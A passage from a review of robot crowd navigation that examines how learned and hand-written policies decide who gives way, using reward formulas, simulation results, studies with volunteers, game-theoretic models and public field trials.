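Chen and colleagues trained three versions, one with right-handed rules, one with left-handed rules and one with none. They tested each version on pairs of mirror-image situations so that the layout could not favour either side. They counted a violation when the robot was on the wrong side for more than half a second. The versions with rules followed them in about 85% of cases. CADRL preferred the right only slightly, by 60 to 40. The version without rules developed stronger habits of its own, but they were inconsistent, since it both passed people and overtook them on the right.

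Rules about which side to pass on work best when people approach head-on, because both parties make a small, predictable adjustment. When paths cross, the choice of side also determines who goes first. A robot that always turned right would pass behind a person coming from its right and in front of one coming from its left, regardless of what either was doing. The rules also have to match local habits. Where people keep left, a robot with right-handed rules would turn into the path of the person it was trying to avoid.

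### Asking people to make room

A robot can also signal that it needs space. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) gives a robot steered by SARL's network the option of beeping as it moves. When it beeps, simulated pedestrians within a half-circle of 1-metre radius move away.

The problem can be modelled as a social dilemma in which the robot and the crowd each choose to give way or insist. Suppose both get 3 points if both give way, and 1 point each if both insist. If only one gives way, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. A side scores most by insisting while the other gives way, but both score less if both insist than if both give way. A robot that keeps making people move aside gains time at first, but eventually they have no room left to move into, and both the crowd and the robot get stuck.

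The reward is meant to keep the robot from either extreme. If the robot beeps when the nearest person is *d* metres away, with *d* below 1, it loses 0.2 × (1 − *d*). If it comes within 20 centimetres of someone without beeping, it loses 0.5 × (0.2 − *d*). Beeping at somebody half a metre away loses it 0.10, nearly twice what SARL's robot loses by waiting one second when it is five seconds from its goal. At 90 centimetres the penalty for beeping is only 0.02, which favours beeping early.

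Nishimura and Yonetani gave the crowding penalty the larger factor, 0.5, so that the robot would be penalised more for crowding people than for beeping at them. But the beep penalty starts at a much greater distance, so it ends up larger. At 10 centimetres, the robot is penalised 0.18 for beeping and 0.05 for getting that close without beeping.

They compared the beeping robot with ordinary SARL in 500 simulated runs for each size of crowd.

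| People | Success, beeping | Success, SARL | Collisions, beeping | Collisions, SARL | Timeouts, beeping | Timeouts, SARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 88.0% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

Beeping almost eliminated timeouts but did not reliably make the robot safer. With ten and fifteen people, the beeping robot collided nearly twice as often as SARL. Nishimura and Yonetani report that it had better success and collision rates overall, but the average collision rates were almost the same, at 7.9% and 8.1%.

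The robot beeped more often as the crowd grew from five people to fifteen, then less often at twenty. Lowering the penalty for beeping raised the success rate with fifteen people but reduced it with twenty, presumably because people had nowhere to go. This fits the argument about a crowd that can no longer make room, but it is weaker evidence for a dilemma, since the simulated people follow a fixed rule and never decide to insist on going first.

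In the published formula, people who hear the beep abandon their course and back away at 0.24 to 0.4 metres per second. Everyone obeys, and nobody is startled or fails to hear it. The results also omit the time these people lose, which is the main drawback of a robot that signals others to move.

### Adjusting the robot after training

A hospital might want the same robot to be assertive on urgent errands and deferential on others. Each cost limit in Yao and colleagues' tests needed its own policy, so with that method the hospital would have to train two and switch between them. The alternative is to train one policy with an adjustable setting. The trainers add an input to the network, vary it from run to run, and change the reward or the robot's abilities to match, so that the network learns a range of behaviour.

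Vaglio and colleagues varied the robot's top speed between 0.2 and 2 metres per second, which changed how much it yielded. The policies trained with SAC and TQC hardly yielded at the lowest top speeds but reached yielding scores of about 25% and 15%, respectively, at the highest. The PPO policy's score fell from about 40% at the lowest top speeds to between 30% and 35% at the highest. An operator who lowered the top speed to make the robot more considerate would have made two of the three policies stop for people less often, although a slower robot may be more considerate in other ways.

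SESN, one of the earlier systems that Malmir and colleagues compare, takes a list of the user's preferences as an input and drives in a simulated factory with obstacles and pedestrians. Learning so many behaviours at once appears to be difficult. On the harder of its maps, SESN succeeded in 93% of runs when training adjusted the difficulty automatically, and in 52% when it did not. A social role, such as courier or guide, could also be an input. The robot would then need training examples of how each role should treat people, which a general instruction to be polite would not provide.

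A risk setting can work without varying the reward. Some learning algorithms, such as TQC, estimate both the average reward an action might lead to and the range of possible rewards. The robot could then judge each action by the average of its worst outcomes, and the operator would choose how many to include.

For the robot five seconds from its goal under SARL's reward, driving on is worth 0.590 if all goes well and −0.25 if it hits someone, while waiting a second is worth 0.531. With a 5% chance of a collision, driving on is worth 0.548 on average, so the robot drives on. If it averages only the worst fifth of outcomes, a quarter of those are collisions and the value of driving on drops to 0.380, so it waits. In this case, it would wait whenever it averaged only the worst 70% or so of outcomes, or a smaller share.

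This calculation assumes that the robot's estimate of the chance of a collision is accurate. Collisions are rare in a well-trained robot's experience, so its estimates of the worst outcomes may be its least reliable. Estimating the range of outcomes also doesn't make a robot cautious by itself. Vaglio and colleagues' TQC policy, which used no such setting after training, had more active collisions than their PPO and SAC policies.

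The crudest adjustment is a rule that overrides the policy. Malmir and colleagues made their robot stop whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold, and they tested four thresholds without retraining the policy. Time to collision is the gap between the robot and a person divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

| Stop if a collision is less than | Collisions, 5 people | Collisions, 10 people | Timeouts, 10 people |
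|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 seconds away | 3.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 second away | 4.1% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 seconds away | 5.2% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 seconds away | 5.7% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping the robot at the last moment helped slightly, but stopping it earlier made matters worse. With ten people, the collision rate almost doubled at the longest threshold. The simulated pedestrians steered around the robot but never slowed down for it, and many walked into it once it had stopped. Even without the stopping rule, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38% of its collisions with ten people. Malmir and colleagues consider a temporary stop the safer failure among real people, who would mostly notice a stationary robot in front of them. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether robots should stop early in a real building,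 but a robot trained in this simulator would learn that stopping is dangerous.

### Who each control expects to give way

Behind each of these controls is an assumption about who has the better claim to the space, which the designers seldom state.

| Control | Who ought to give way | When the robot may still go first |
|---|---|---|
| Yield reward | The robot, to anyone close in front of it | When the person is to one side of the yield zone |
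| Cost limit | The robot, in most encounters | Until it has used up its allowance of intrusion |
| Predicted-path penalty | The robot, to people whose path it would block | When it can clear the path early enough |
| Penalty for changing a person's walk | The robot, if moving would disturb the person more than stopping | When the person needs to adjust only slightly |
| Passing-side rules | Both, each towards their own side | When the rules happen to put it in front |
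| Beeping | People, when the robot asks | When the time saved is worth the penalty |
| Run-time setting | Whomever the operator decides | When the setting favours speed |

Most of these methods give people priority, but they differ in whom they protect. The yield reward protects whoever is nearest, even someone standing still. The predicted-path penalty protects moving people, and for someone standing still it protects only the space they occupy. A robot trained with the yield reward would stop in front of a man reading a noticeboard, while one trained with the predicted-path penalty would drive around him.

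None of the published formulas includes how hard it is for a particular person to give way. Someone on crutches and someone strolling with a coffee get the same consideration if their positions and speeds are the same, and a slower walker may get less because their forecast path is shorter. The formulas also leave out the urgency of the robot's errand unless an operator supplies it. A designer could add both as inputs, but would then have to decide how many seconds of delay to a pedestrian an urgent delivery justifies.

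## How people respond to robots that yield and robots that do not

Simulated pedestrians follow rules that a programmer wrote about when to step aside. To find out what real people do, researchers have put volunteers in the path of robots and recorded who gave way and how the volunteers felt. Hardly any of these experiments used a learned policy. In most, the robot followed a script or a hand-written rule, or a person drove it by remote control. The experiments show how people respond to the way a robot moves, and people would probably respond similarly to a robot that moved the same way under a learned policy.

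### Who goes first at a crossing

In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), seven volunteers walked across a gymnasium while a wheeled robot crossed their path at a right angle. The robot drove in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second, whatever the walker did. Walls 2 metres high hid it until the walker came through a gap between them. The team timed the robot's start so that it would reach the crossing point up to 0.6 seconds before or after the walker. They then calculated, moment by moment, how close the two would come if both kept their speed and direction, and which would pass first.

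When two people's paths cross, the one who is slightly ahead usually goes first, and the other slows down or turns to pass behind. But in 70 of the 174 trials in which the volunteers were ahead, they let the robot go first. Excluding trials in which they were so far ahead that neither party had to avoid the other, they did so in about 63%. This took more effort than staying ahead would have. To stay ahead, walkers typically had to widen the predicted gap by only 7 centimetres, whereas changing places shifted it by 90.

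Vassallo and colleagues suggest that passing in front of the robot felt dangerous. The walkers did not know what controlled it or where it was going, they had little experience of such machines, and it looked heavy enough to hurt their legs. But the experiment could not show whether they gave way because it was a robot or because it never reacted to them.

The same team therefore programmed the robot to follow human crossing rules in a study with ten volunteers, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2018). The robot changed course 2 metres before the crossing point, turning to pass behind a walker who was ahead of it or in front of one who was behind.

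| | Robot at constant speed | Robot following human rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 243 | 279 |
| Walker ahead at the start, and went first | 104 | 144 |
| Walker ahead at the start, but gave way | 70 | 22 |
| Walker behind at the start, and gave way | 69 | 110 |
| Walker behind at the start, but went first | 0 | 3 |

With this robot, walkers gave up their lead in only 13% of the trials in which they had one. The robot's behaviour probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all. The team told the earlier volunteers that an obstacle might get in their way, and told the later ones that the robot might adapt to them. The robot also helped to preserve the order by turning out of the way of anyone who was ahead.

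The rule-following robot yielded when it was behind and went first when it was ahead. Walkers accepted both, and let it go first in 110 of the 113 trials in which it had the lead. They also gave way to the constant-speed robot, and nobody collided with it. A robot trained under SARL's reward among people like these would learn to hold its course, because they would almost never let it hit them. However, the volunteers were watching for something to come through the gap, and one cannot expect people in a hospital corridor to do the same.

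Walkers also respond differently to different kinds of machine. In one experiment, 28 people walked in a crowd through a gate 2.2 metres wide with either a person driving a powered wheelchair or Pepper, a remotely steered humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. About half kept their place in the order. Of those who changed places, more than 80% let the wheelchair go ahead, but more than 80% overtook Pepper. People also held back when the wheelchair moved as slowly as Pepper, at about half a metre per second, so speed does not explain the difference. They were probably being considerate to the person in the wheelchair, and might not have done the same for an empty robot of the same size.

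Mavrogiannis, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) had groups of three people share a room with a robot controlled by an operator or by one of two navigation algorithms. The method of control affected how much people accelerated. This suggests that some ways of driving make people adjust their walk more than others do, but acceleration alone is not enough to tell who went first.

### Distance, speed and time to collision

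People may not mind giving way to a robot, and they may find an encounter unpleasant even when they go first. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers each walked towards a robot five times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide, rating their comfort from 1 to 5 each time. They believed that the robot drove itself, but an operator steered it around them by remote control. The average rating was 4.04 for the half who met the robot at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 for the half who met it at 2.8 metres per second, about twice walking pace.

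The team compared the ratings with six measurements of each encounter, including the shortest time to collision, which Malmir and colleagues used in their stopping rule. If the robot and walker are 2 metres apart and the walker is moving at 1.4 metres per second, the time to collision is 0.7 seconds with the slow robot and 0.5 seconds with the fast one. The calculation uses only the speed along the line between them, so it gives a time to collision even when they will pass side by side.

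The table gives the distance correlation between each measurement and comfort. Distance correlation ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, and it also detects relationships that rise and then fall.

| Measurement | Correlation with comfort | Distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 0.27 | Yes |
| Shortest distance | 0.22 | Yes |
| Robot's speed | 0.21 | Yes |
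| Distance at the shortest time to collision | 0.20 | Yes |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.17 | No |
| Sharpest turn | 0.11 | No |

All of these are fairly weak, and the first four are too similar to rank confidently. The analysis also seems to treat the 158 usable trials as independent, although each volunteer contributed about five. This overstates the certainty, especially for speed, which differed only between volunteers.

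In the corridor measurements, people's comfort rose steeply with the robot's passing distance up to about half a metre, then levelled off. SARL's discomfort penalty applies only when the gap is under 20 centimetres, so a robot could avoid the penalty and still pass closer than these people liked. The comparison is rough because the corridor distances may not have been measured from surface to surface, as SARL's are.

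Jafari and colleagues combined all six measurements into a score that predicts whether a walker is comfortable (a rating of 4 or 5). Walkers were comfortable in 78% of the trials in which the score predicted comfort and in 49% of the others, so comfort was 1.6 times as likely when the score predicted it. Jafari and colleagues describe it as almost four times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

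The score was right in 96 of 145 trials, one more than if every walker had been labelled comfortable. The team also chose the thresholds by eye and tested the score on the data they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse with new people. They suggest using it to reward robots for comfortable paths, but a robot trained on the score in its current form would lose reward in many encounters that people did not mind, and might learn to hold back unnecessarily.

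### Do people dislike assertive robots or unpredictable ones?

Distance and speed do not capture how a robot moves from moment to moment. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, compared remote-controlled driving with two hand-written controllers based on the social force model, one reacting to distance and the other to time to collision. The volunteers match those in the comfort-prediction study exactly in number, ages and trust ratings, so the two papers probably describe the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

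Volunteers found the time-based controller more comfortable than the distance-based one, with median ratings of 4 and 3. They were even more comfortable with the remote-controlled robot at 1.4 metres per second, although that difference was only just distinguishable from chance. This is surprising if comfort depends on distance and time to collision. The time-based controller and the remote-controlled robot both kept about a metre away at their closest, but the time-based controller left more time to collision (0.94 seconds compared with 0.71) and drove more slowly near people. The remote-controlled robot stood out for its smoothness, which volunteers rated at a median of 5, against 4 for the time-based controller.

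A later experiment indicates what people may have disliked. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot Using a Predictive Social Force Model* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) reports 200 head-on encounters between a robot and ten young men. Both versions of the time-based controller slowed down early and almost stopped just before reaching the walker. Some of the men read this as uncertainty and reported more discomfort. They were evidently a minority, since one of the two versions had the highest median comfort rating of the four controllers tested. However, the ratings overlapped a good deal, and the sample was narrow, since all ten men were mechanical engineering recruits who already trusted robots.

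The comparison is between two ways of yielding. The remote-controlled robot kept its speed and steered around people, while the time-based controller both steered and slowed down. The results suggest that in a head-on encounter people prefer a smooth turn to a sudden loss of speed. They do not show that people prefer an assertive robot to a hesitant one, because none of these robots was assertive in the sense of making the pedestrian do the avoiding.

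Stopping may be more welcome when a person crosses the robot's path than when they approach it head-on. In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, participants steered a robot to show how they would expect it to move when a person crossed its way. They favoured driving straight towards the goal and stopping if the person might collide with the robot. The two results are compatible because stopping short of a crossing settles who goes first and lets the pedestrian walk on, while stopping in front of an oncoming pedestrian does not settle which side to pass on.

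Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, designed a hand-written controller to make that choice early. The robot has a preference *z*, which is positive for passing on the left, negative for the right and zero for going straight on. If it has no initial bias and someone is walking straight at it, the preference changes at the rate

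$$\dot z = -d\,z + u \tanh(\alpha z)$$

where *d* pulls the preference back to zero, α strengthens any preference that already exists, and *u* is the robot's attention, which grows as the person approaches. Close to zero, the preference grows at a rate of *uα* − *d*. While attention is below *d*/α, small deviations die away and the robot drives straight on. Above that value, the slightest deviation grows until the robot has committed itself to one side.

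In the trial, the team tested the robot with people who passed on the left, passed on the right or walked on as if unaware of it. The team designed the tests to show that the robot can break a deadlock with somebody who does nothing to help. The tests are little guide to how people would respond of their own accord, because the team decided what each person did.

An experiment that separated assertive from unpredictable behaviour would need at least four robots: one that predictably goes first, one that predictably gives way, and an erratic version of each. None of the studies described here made this comparison. The constant-speed robot in the gymnasium shows that regular motion is not enough to make a robot predictable to the people around it. Someone who knew its script could easily have predicted its motion, but the walkers did not know the script, and they kept out of the robot's way.

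### How a learned path looks from close by

Developers usually watch a learned policy from above, as dots moving on a plan. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a path that looks sociable from above also feels sociable to someone in the robot's way. In virtual reality, 24 participants watched a robot pass through two groups of three pedestrians. They watched from overhead, from the viewpoint of the nearest pedestrian, whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and from that of the furthest, whom it passed at 2.53 metres. The robot replayed a path from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a path from the dynamic window approach, or the learned path with an added nod to the viewer.

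Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on sociability (e.g. warm, likeable) and on disturbance (e.g. scary, creepy).

| Viewpoint | Path | Sociability | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Dynamic window approach | 3.90 | 2.39 |
| Overhead | Learned | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Overhead | Learned, with nod | 3.99 | 2.07 |
| Furthest pedestrian | Dynamic window approach | 3.96 | 2.29 |
| Furthest pedestrian | Learned | 4.00 | 1.92 |
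| Furthest pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 4.71 | 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | Dynamic window approach | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| Nearest pedestrian | Learned | 3.50 | 2.51 |
| Nearest pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 4.48 | 2.91 |

Participants found the robot more disturbing when they watched from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint than from overhead. They also rated it less sociable on average, but that difference could have been due to chance. The effect on disturbance was modest, and all the averages were in the lower half of the scale. Still, a developer who judges a robot only from above is likely to underestimate how much it bothers the person it passes most closely.

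From the nearest viewpoint, the learned path seemed more sociable than the one from the dynamic window approach, although both passed at the same distance. Agrawal and colleagues note that the learned policy moved over earlier, which may have made the robot's intention clearer. The experiment used only one path from each method, so it cannot show that learned policies are more sociable in general.

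The nod raised the sociability rating by about a point from close up but did not make the robot less disturbing. People may also have liked that the robot slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding. A pedestrian could easily have read this as an offer to go first, but the participants could not respond to it because their viewpoint moved along a fixed path. The experiment therefore measured how considerate the robot seemed, but not whether a signal changes who gives way.

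### The game of chicken

If people prefer a robot that gives way, the obvious design is one that always does so. The usual objection is that people will notice and stop giving way themselves. Game theorists model such conflicts as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both lose badly if neither does. Suppose that the robot and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, with the following losses:

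| | Robot gives way | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gives way | Each loses half a second | Pedestrian loses 1 second, robot loses nothing |
| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses nothing, robot loses 1 second | Collision, as bad for each as losing 20 seconds |

If the robot always gives way, the pedestrian does best to go every time. Suppose instead that the robot goes with probability *q*. The pedestrian then loses 20*q* seconds on average by going and 0.5 + 0.5*q* by giving way, so giving way is better once

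$$q > \frac{0.5}{19.5} = \frac{1}{39}$$

A calculating pedestrian would therefore yield every time as long as the robot held its course in slightly more than one in 39 encounters, because a collision is much worse than a short wait.

A harmless robot is less able to make pedestrians give way. If bumping into it were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, it would have to hold its course in more than a fifth of encounters to get them to yield. The threat of a collision also works only if the robot would actually hit someone. Most robots brake first, so a pedestrian who knows this has little reason to fear a collision.

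Real encounters take several seconds, so each side can watch what the other does before deciding. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this for self-driving vehicles and pedestrians. In its version, called sequential chicken, both sides choose a speed at each turn as they approach the crossing.

In a simplified version with the losses above, the two players face the situation in the table at the last turn before the crossing. If both want the same thing and neither has priority, each goes with a probability of 1 in 39 and loses about half a second on average. At any earlier turn, a player who yields to one that keeps going loses a full second, so both do better to hold course and leave the decision to the last turn. They then collide in one encounter in 1,521 (39 × 39). A robot with 500 such encounters a day would hit someone about every three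 days, which no operator would accept.

People in the gymnasium usually finished avoiding the robot well before they were closest to it, and many gave way when they could have gone first. They seem to have valued settling the encounter early and comfortably more than the half second or so they might have saved by insisting on going first.

### Would people make a yielding robot wait?

How long a robot waits if everyone goes first depends on how busy the place is. Suppose it needs a gap of *g* seconds in a stream of people who pass at random, λ of them per second. Its average wait is

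$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda g} - \lambda g - 1}{\lambda}$$

If people pass at random, about one every ten seconds, a robot that always yields and needs a 3-second gap to move waits half a second on average. The average wait rises to 16 seconds with one person per second, and to more than three minutes with two per second. Such a robot would therefore manage well in a quiet corridor but hardly move at a station entrance, even if nobody tried to exploit it.

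If one person in ten stopped to let the robot through, and the people behind them stopped too, the robot's average wait in the busiest of these streams would fall sharply, to five seconds or less. The robot would have to recognise the offer and accept it promptly, or both it and the people who had stopped would be left waiting.

The gymnasium experiments suggest that many people would make such an offer, but the results also partly support the objection. Walkers who were ahead gave up their lead far more often to the robot that never reacted than to the one that made room for them, so people do take priority when a robot offers it. However, they did not take advantage of the rule-following robot when it was ahead. A robot that yields when it is behind and goes when it is ahead can apparently be considerate without waiting for everyone.

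None of these experiments lasted long enough to properly test the objection, which is about people who have learned from repeated encounters that a robot will always stop. The volunteers met their robots a few dozen times at most and had no reason to hurry. An office worker who passes the same robot every morning might well stop giving way to it.

Some people obstruct robots deliberately. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, observed children who persistently blocked a robot's way in a Japanese shopping mall. Some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. The team built a statistical model to predict when abuse was likely, and children abused the robot less when it used the model to leave in time.

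The children probably blocked the robot because they were curious to see what it would do, or enjoyed having power over it. The game of chicken does not explain this behaviour, because they were not trying to get past the robot and gained no time by blocking it. Given those motives, holding its course would be a poor remedy, since the robot would be driving at a child who wanted to see whether it would stop. Moving away before a group gathers is safer, but it in effect lets the children decide where the robot goes.

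### Differences between people

The volunteers in these experiments were mostly young and healthy. The six experiments with known ages had about 110 participants, with average ages ranging from 23 to 33. Vassallo and colleagues accepted only people without conditions that might affect their walking, and nobody in the gate experiment had impaired mobility, sight or hearing. The results therefore cannot show whether older or disabled people give way as readily, or how difficult it is for them. A healthy walker can give way by slowing down for a moment, but someone with a walking frame may be unable to change speed in time, and someone with poor sight may not notice the robot until it is close.

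The studies also provide little evidence about how inattentive people respond. Nearly all the volunteers knew that a robot was coming, and the unaware pedestrians in Cathcart and colleagues' study were participants acting the role. People on their phones would presumably give way later or not at all, which is why some researchers train robots among simulated people who ignore robots.

In the virtual-reality study, participants' anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation in how sociable they found the robot, but had no clear relationship with how disturbing they found it. A robot that passes too closely may therefore bother people who like robots as much as people who don't.

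Repeated encounters had no consistent effect on comfort. Across the five passes in the corridor, the average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.81 for the slower robot and rose from 3.44 to the same 3.81 for the faster one. With 16 people in each group, either trend could be due to chance, but if the rise is real, people may get used to a fast robot within minutes.

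## Trials of crowd-navigation robots among the public

Researchers usually test learned policies in simulation or with a few recruited participants, and only a few have tested them among passers-by. In 2017, Chen and colleagues ran the SA-CADRL vehicle through a busy building at MIT. In *DRL-VO*, Xie and Dames (2023) sent a small robot through hallways at Temple University in Philadelphia while students were changing classes. Yao and colleagues tested their robot on an outdoor terrace, and in *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested theirs in a science museum on a holiday.

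For comparison, two robots with hand-written controllers have had more extensive trials. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in the market streets of Lausanne, and *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly two hours of driving around a university campus in Munich.

| Trial | Extent | Crowd | Robot's speed | Supervision | Contacts, interventions and stops | Pedestrians' reactions |
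|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MIT | 10 runs, over 500 m, at least 7 minutes | 10 people a minute within 2 m | 1.2 m/s | Driver walking 5 m behind | No interventions | Not measured |
| Xie and Dames, Temple | 5 runs, 574 m, about 23 minutes | From a nearly empty hallway to the rush between classes | 0.4 m/s on average | Not stated | No collisions reported | Described, not measured |
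| Yao and colleagues, terrace | Number of runs not stated | Single people and dense groups | Not stated | Not stated | Not counted | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues, museum | 20 crossings | Often about 10 people to get around | Limit of 1 m/s | Supervisor holding the robot's handle | No significant collisions or freezing; supervisor's stops not stated | Not measured |
| Paez-Granados and colleagues, Lausanne (not learned) | 110 trials, about 5 km | Up to about 1 person per square metre | Not stated | Operator on board and a second supervisor | 7 contacts, 5 emergency stops | Distances only |
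| Samavi and colleagues, Munich (not learned) | 6.73 km, 1 hour 52 minutes | About 3 people in view on average | 1 m/s on average | Operator with a hand-held computer | 49 takeovers; collisions not stated | Not measured |

The distance at MIT and the durations at MIT and Temple are calculated from the teams' figures for goals, distances and speeds. None of the teams recorded who gave way.

### Learned policies on two campuses and a terrace

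At MIT, somebody came within 2 metres of the vehicle every six seconds on average. These people were tourists and students walking between lectures, and none of them worked on the project. A conventional planner kept the vehicle clear of walls and gave the learned policy a set of free directions to choose from, so the policy mainly decided how to deal with people. Chen and colleagues report that the vehicle kept a safe distance and generally passed people on the right. They counted how often it followed that rule in simulation but give no count for the campus.

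The ten runs are weak evidence that the vehicle yielded to anyone. SA-CADRL had trained among copies of itself, each of which did part of the avoiding. Yao and colleagues' cross-test showed that even a robot that relies on people stepping aside seldom hits anyone as long as they do so. Attentive students could easily have stepped aside for a vehicle moving at walking pace, so an assertive policy and a deferential one might both have finished without an intervention.

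Xie and Dames designed their reward to put the whole burden of avoiding collisions on the robot, arguing that a designer cannot control what people do. The reward penalises headings that would lead to a collision if the people nearby kept their speed and direction. But their simulated pedestrians also kept away from the robot, because an extra force pushed them away from it more strongly than from one another.

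Real students behaved much like the simulated ones. Most of those who noticed the robot kept well away from it. People often stopped to watch it, which also let it go first, whether or not they meant to. In a hallway 5 metres wide, the robot averaged 0.41 metres per second when the hallway was nearly empty, 0.43 in a medium crowd and 0.41 in the densest one. Xie and Dames regard this steady speed as a strength. The robot may have kept its speed by finding ways around people or because people made room for it, but nobody measured how much each contributed.

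The terrace runs include one of the few published descriptions of a learned policy yielding outside the laboratory. The robot began to slow down for someone crossing its path, turned towards the space behind them half a second later, and was past them a second after that. Yao and colleagues also describe drives through dense groups and drives of more than 20 metres, but they do not say whether the people were passers-by or had agreed to take part. The open terrace suited the policy, which had trained without walls or furniture. The team plans to run larger trials and count interventions once the robot can handle fixed obstacles.

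More recent papers still present real-world runs mainly as demonstrations. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a robot trained entirely in simulation drove through a busy corridor in a teaching building and looped around a crowded lobby, where two people approached it while an obstacle blocked its right side. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows one collision-free run in an exhibition venue. Its robot received only people's positions from a laser scanner, not whether they had noticed it. The paper presents the run as a check that the sensing works and calls for larger field studies. Vaglio and colleagues also gave no count of runs for their TurtleBot, which met participants instead of passers-by.

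### Following the crowd through a museum

Zhu and colleagues sidestep much of the question of who should yield by having the robot join people who are already going its way. A learned policy picks a point for the robot to head for, and a conventional planner steers towards it while keeping away from people. The reward pays for arriving, for each metre of progress, and for moving with a group:

$$r_{\text{follow}} = \max_j \; e^{-(\Delta v_j/0.5)^2}\; e^{-(\Delta\theta_j/15^\circ)^2}\; e^{-d_j^2}$$

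Here Δ*v*<sub>j</sub> is the difference in speed between the robot and group *j* in metres per second, Δθ<sub>j</sub> is the difference in direction, and *d*<sub>j</sub> is the distance in metres to the group's nearest member. A robot that is 1 metre behind a group and matches its speed and direction earns 0.37. If their directions differ by 30 degrees, it earns less than 0.01.

A robot that follows a group has fewer conflicts, because people coming the other way have already moved aside for the group. They still have to adjust, but mostly to other people. The reward has no penalty for collisions or closeness. The planner handles both, and it assumes that people will keep their current speed and direction.

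In simulation, the robot's safety depended heavily on whether people reacted to it. Among recorded pedestrians, who could not react, it came within half a metre of somebody in 12% of runs, compared with 71% for SARL. The simulator counted any such approach as a collision, so these figures include near misses. None of the methods compared had any collisions when simulated pedestrians avoided the robot.

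The team chose a wide area of the museum with few fixed obstacles and had the robot cross it 20 times. They limited its speed to 1 metre per second and its turning rate to 45 degrees per second. Its only camera faced forwards, so the robot could not see people beside or behind it. A laser scanner located the robot and served as a safeguard against collisions. The robot used the policy from the simulator unchanged.

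In one crossing the robot joined two groups going its way and avoided a third. In another it drove against a flow of at least three groups, and in another it cut across a flow. The last two are the most relevant to who yields, because the robot could not just follow the people in front of it. Zhu and colleagues report that it got through without a collision, but do not say whether the people it met slowed down or changed course. They also took the robot to Expo 2025 in Osaka, but give no figures from there.

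### What a supervisor changes

The museum robot moved by itself only while a supervisor held its handle. Zhu and colleagues took this precaution to protect visitors who did not know about the experiment, and they state that they would not have been allowed to run it without the precaution. This was reasonable, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

A supervisor walked with the robot, which may have affected how much room visitors gave it. The team had based the robot on an open design for guiding blind people, so some visitors may have thought the supervisor was blind and made more room than they would have for a robot on its own. In the gate experiment, people gave way more readily to an occupied wheelchair than to the robot Pepper. But visitors who assumed that the supervisor was steering may have felt safe passing closely.

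The supervisor could also prevent a collision by releasing the handle, which stopped the robot. If the supervisor did this whenever somebody came too close, the 20 crossings would show how safe the robot and supervisor were together, and the policy alone could be much less safe. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor released the handle. Without that number, the absence of freezing is also hard to interpret, because a stop that began when the handle was released would not be counted as freezing by the robot.

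The supervisor also affected how the robot drove. The planner treated the robot and the supervisor beside it as one circle a metre across, so the robot would not enter gaps that were only wide enough for itself. Without the supervisor, the same policy might pass between people standing closer together. In this respect, the museum trial probably made the robot look more considerate than it would be alone.

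Supervisors were less conspicuous in some other trials. The driver at MIT walked about 5 metres behind the vehicle, so people approaching from the front might not have connected the two. In the Caltech cafeteria, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. In Lausanne, the operator stood on the robot, so passers-by saw a person riding a vehicle.

Researchers could estimate a supervisor's influence by having the same person walk the same route with the same machine, but steer it by hand. Any difference from the autonomous runs in how far people moved aside would be due to the way the robot drove. A second comparison, with the supervisor holding a wireless stop button some distance away, would show how much people had been responding to the person at the handle. An ethics committee might want to see many safe supervised runs before allowing the second comparison.

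### Two hand-written controllers on the street

The Lausanne trials are the most informative about contact with pedestrians. In them, Qolo, a powered vehicle on which people who cannot walk ride standing up, drove through a farmers' market and a Christmas market. Paez-Granados and colleagues argue that a robot that stops suddenly in a crowd can be dangerous, because people do not expect it to stop and may stumble over it. They therefore designed Qolo to keep moving after a light contact, sliding past the person and using a sensor in its bumper to limit the force.

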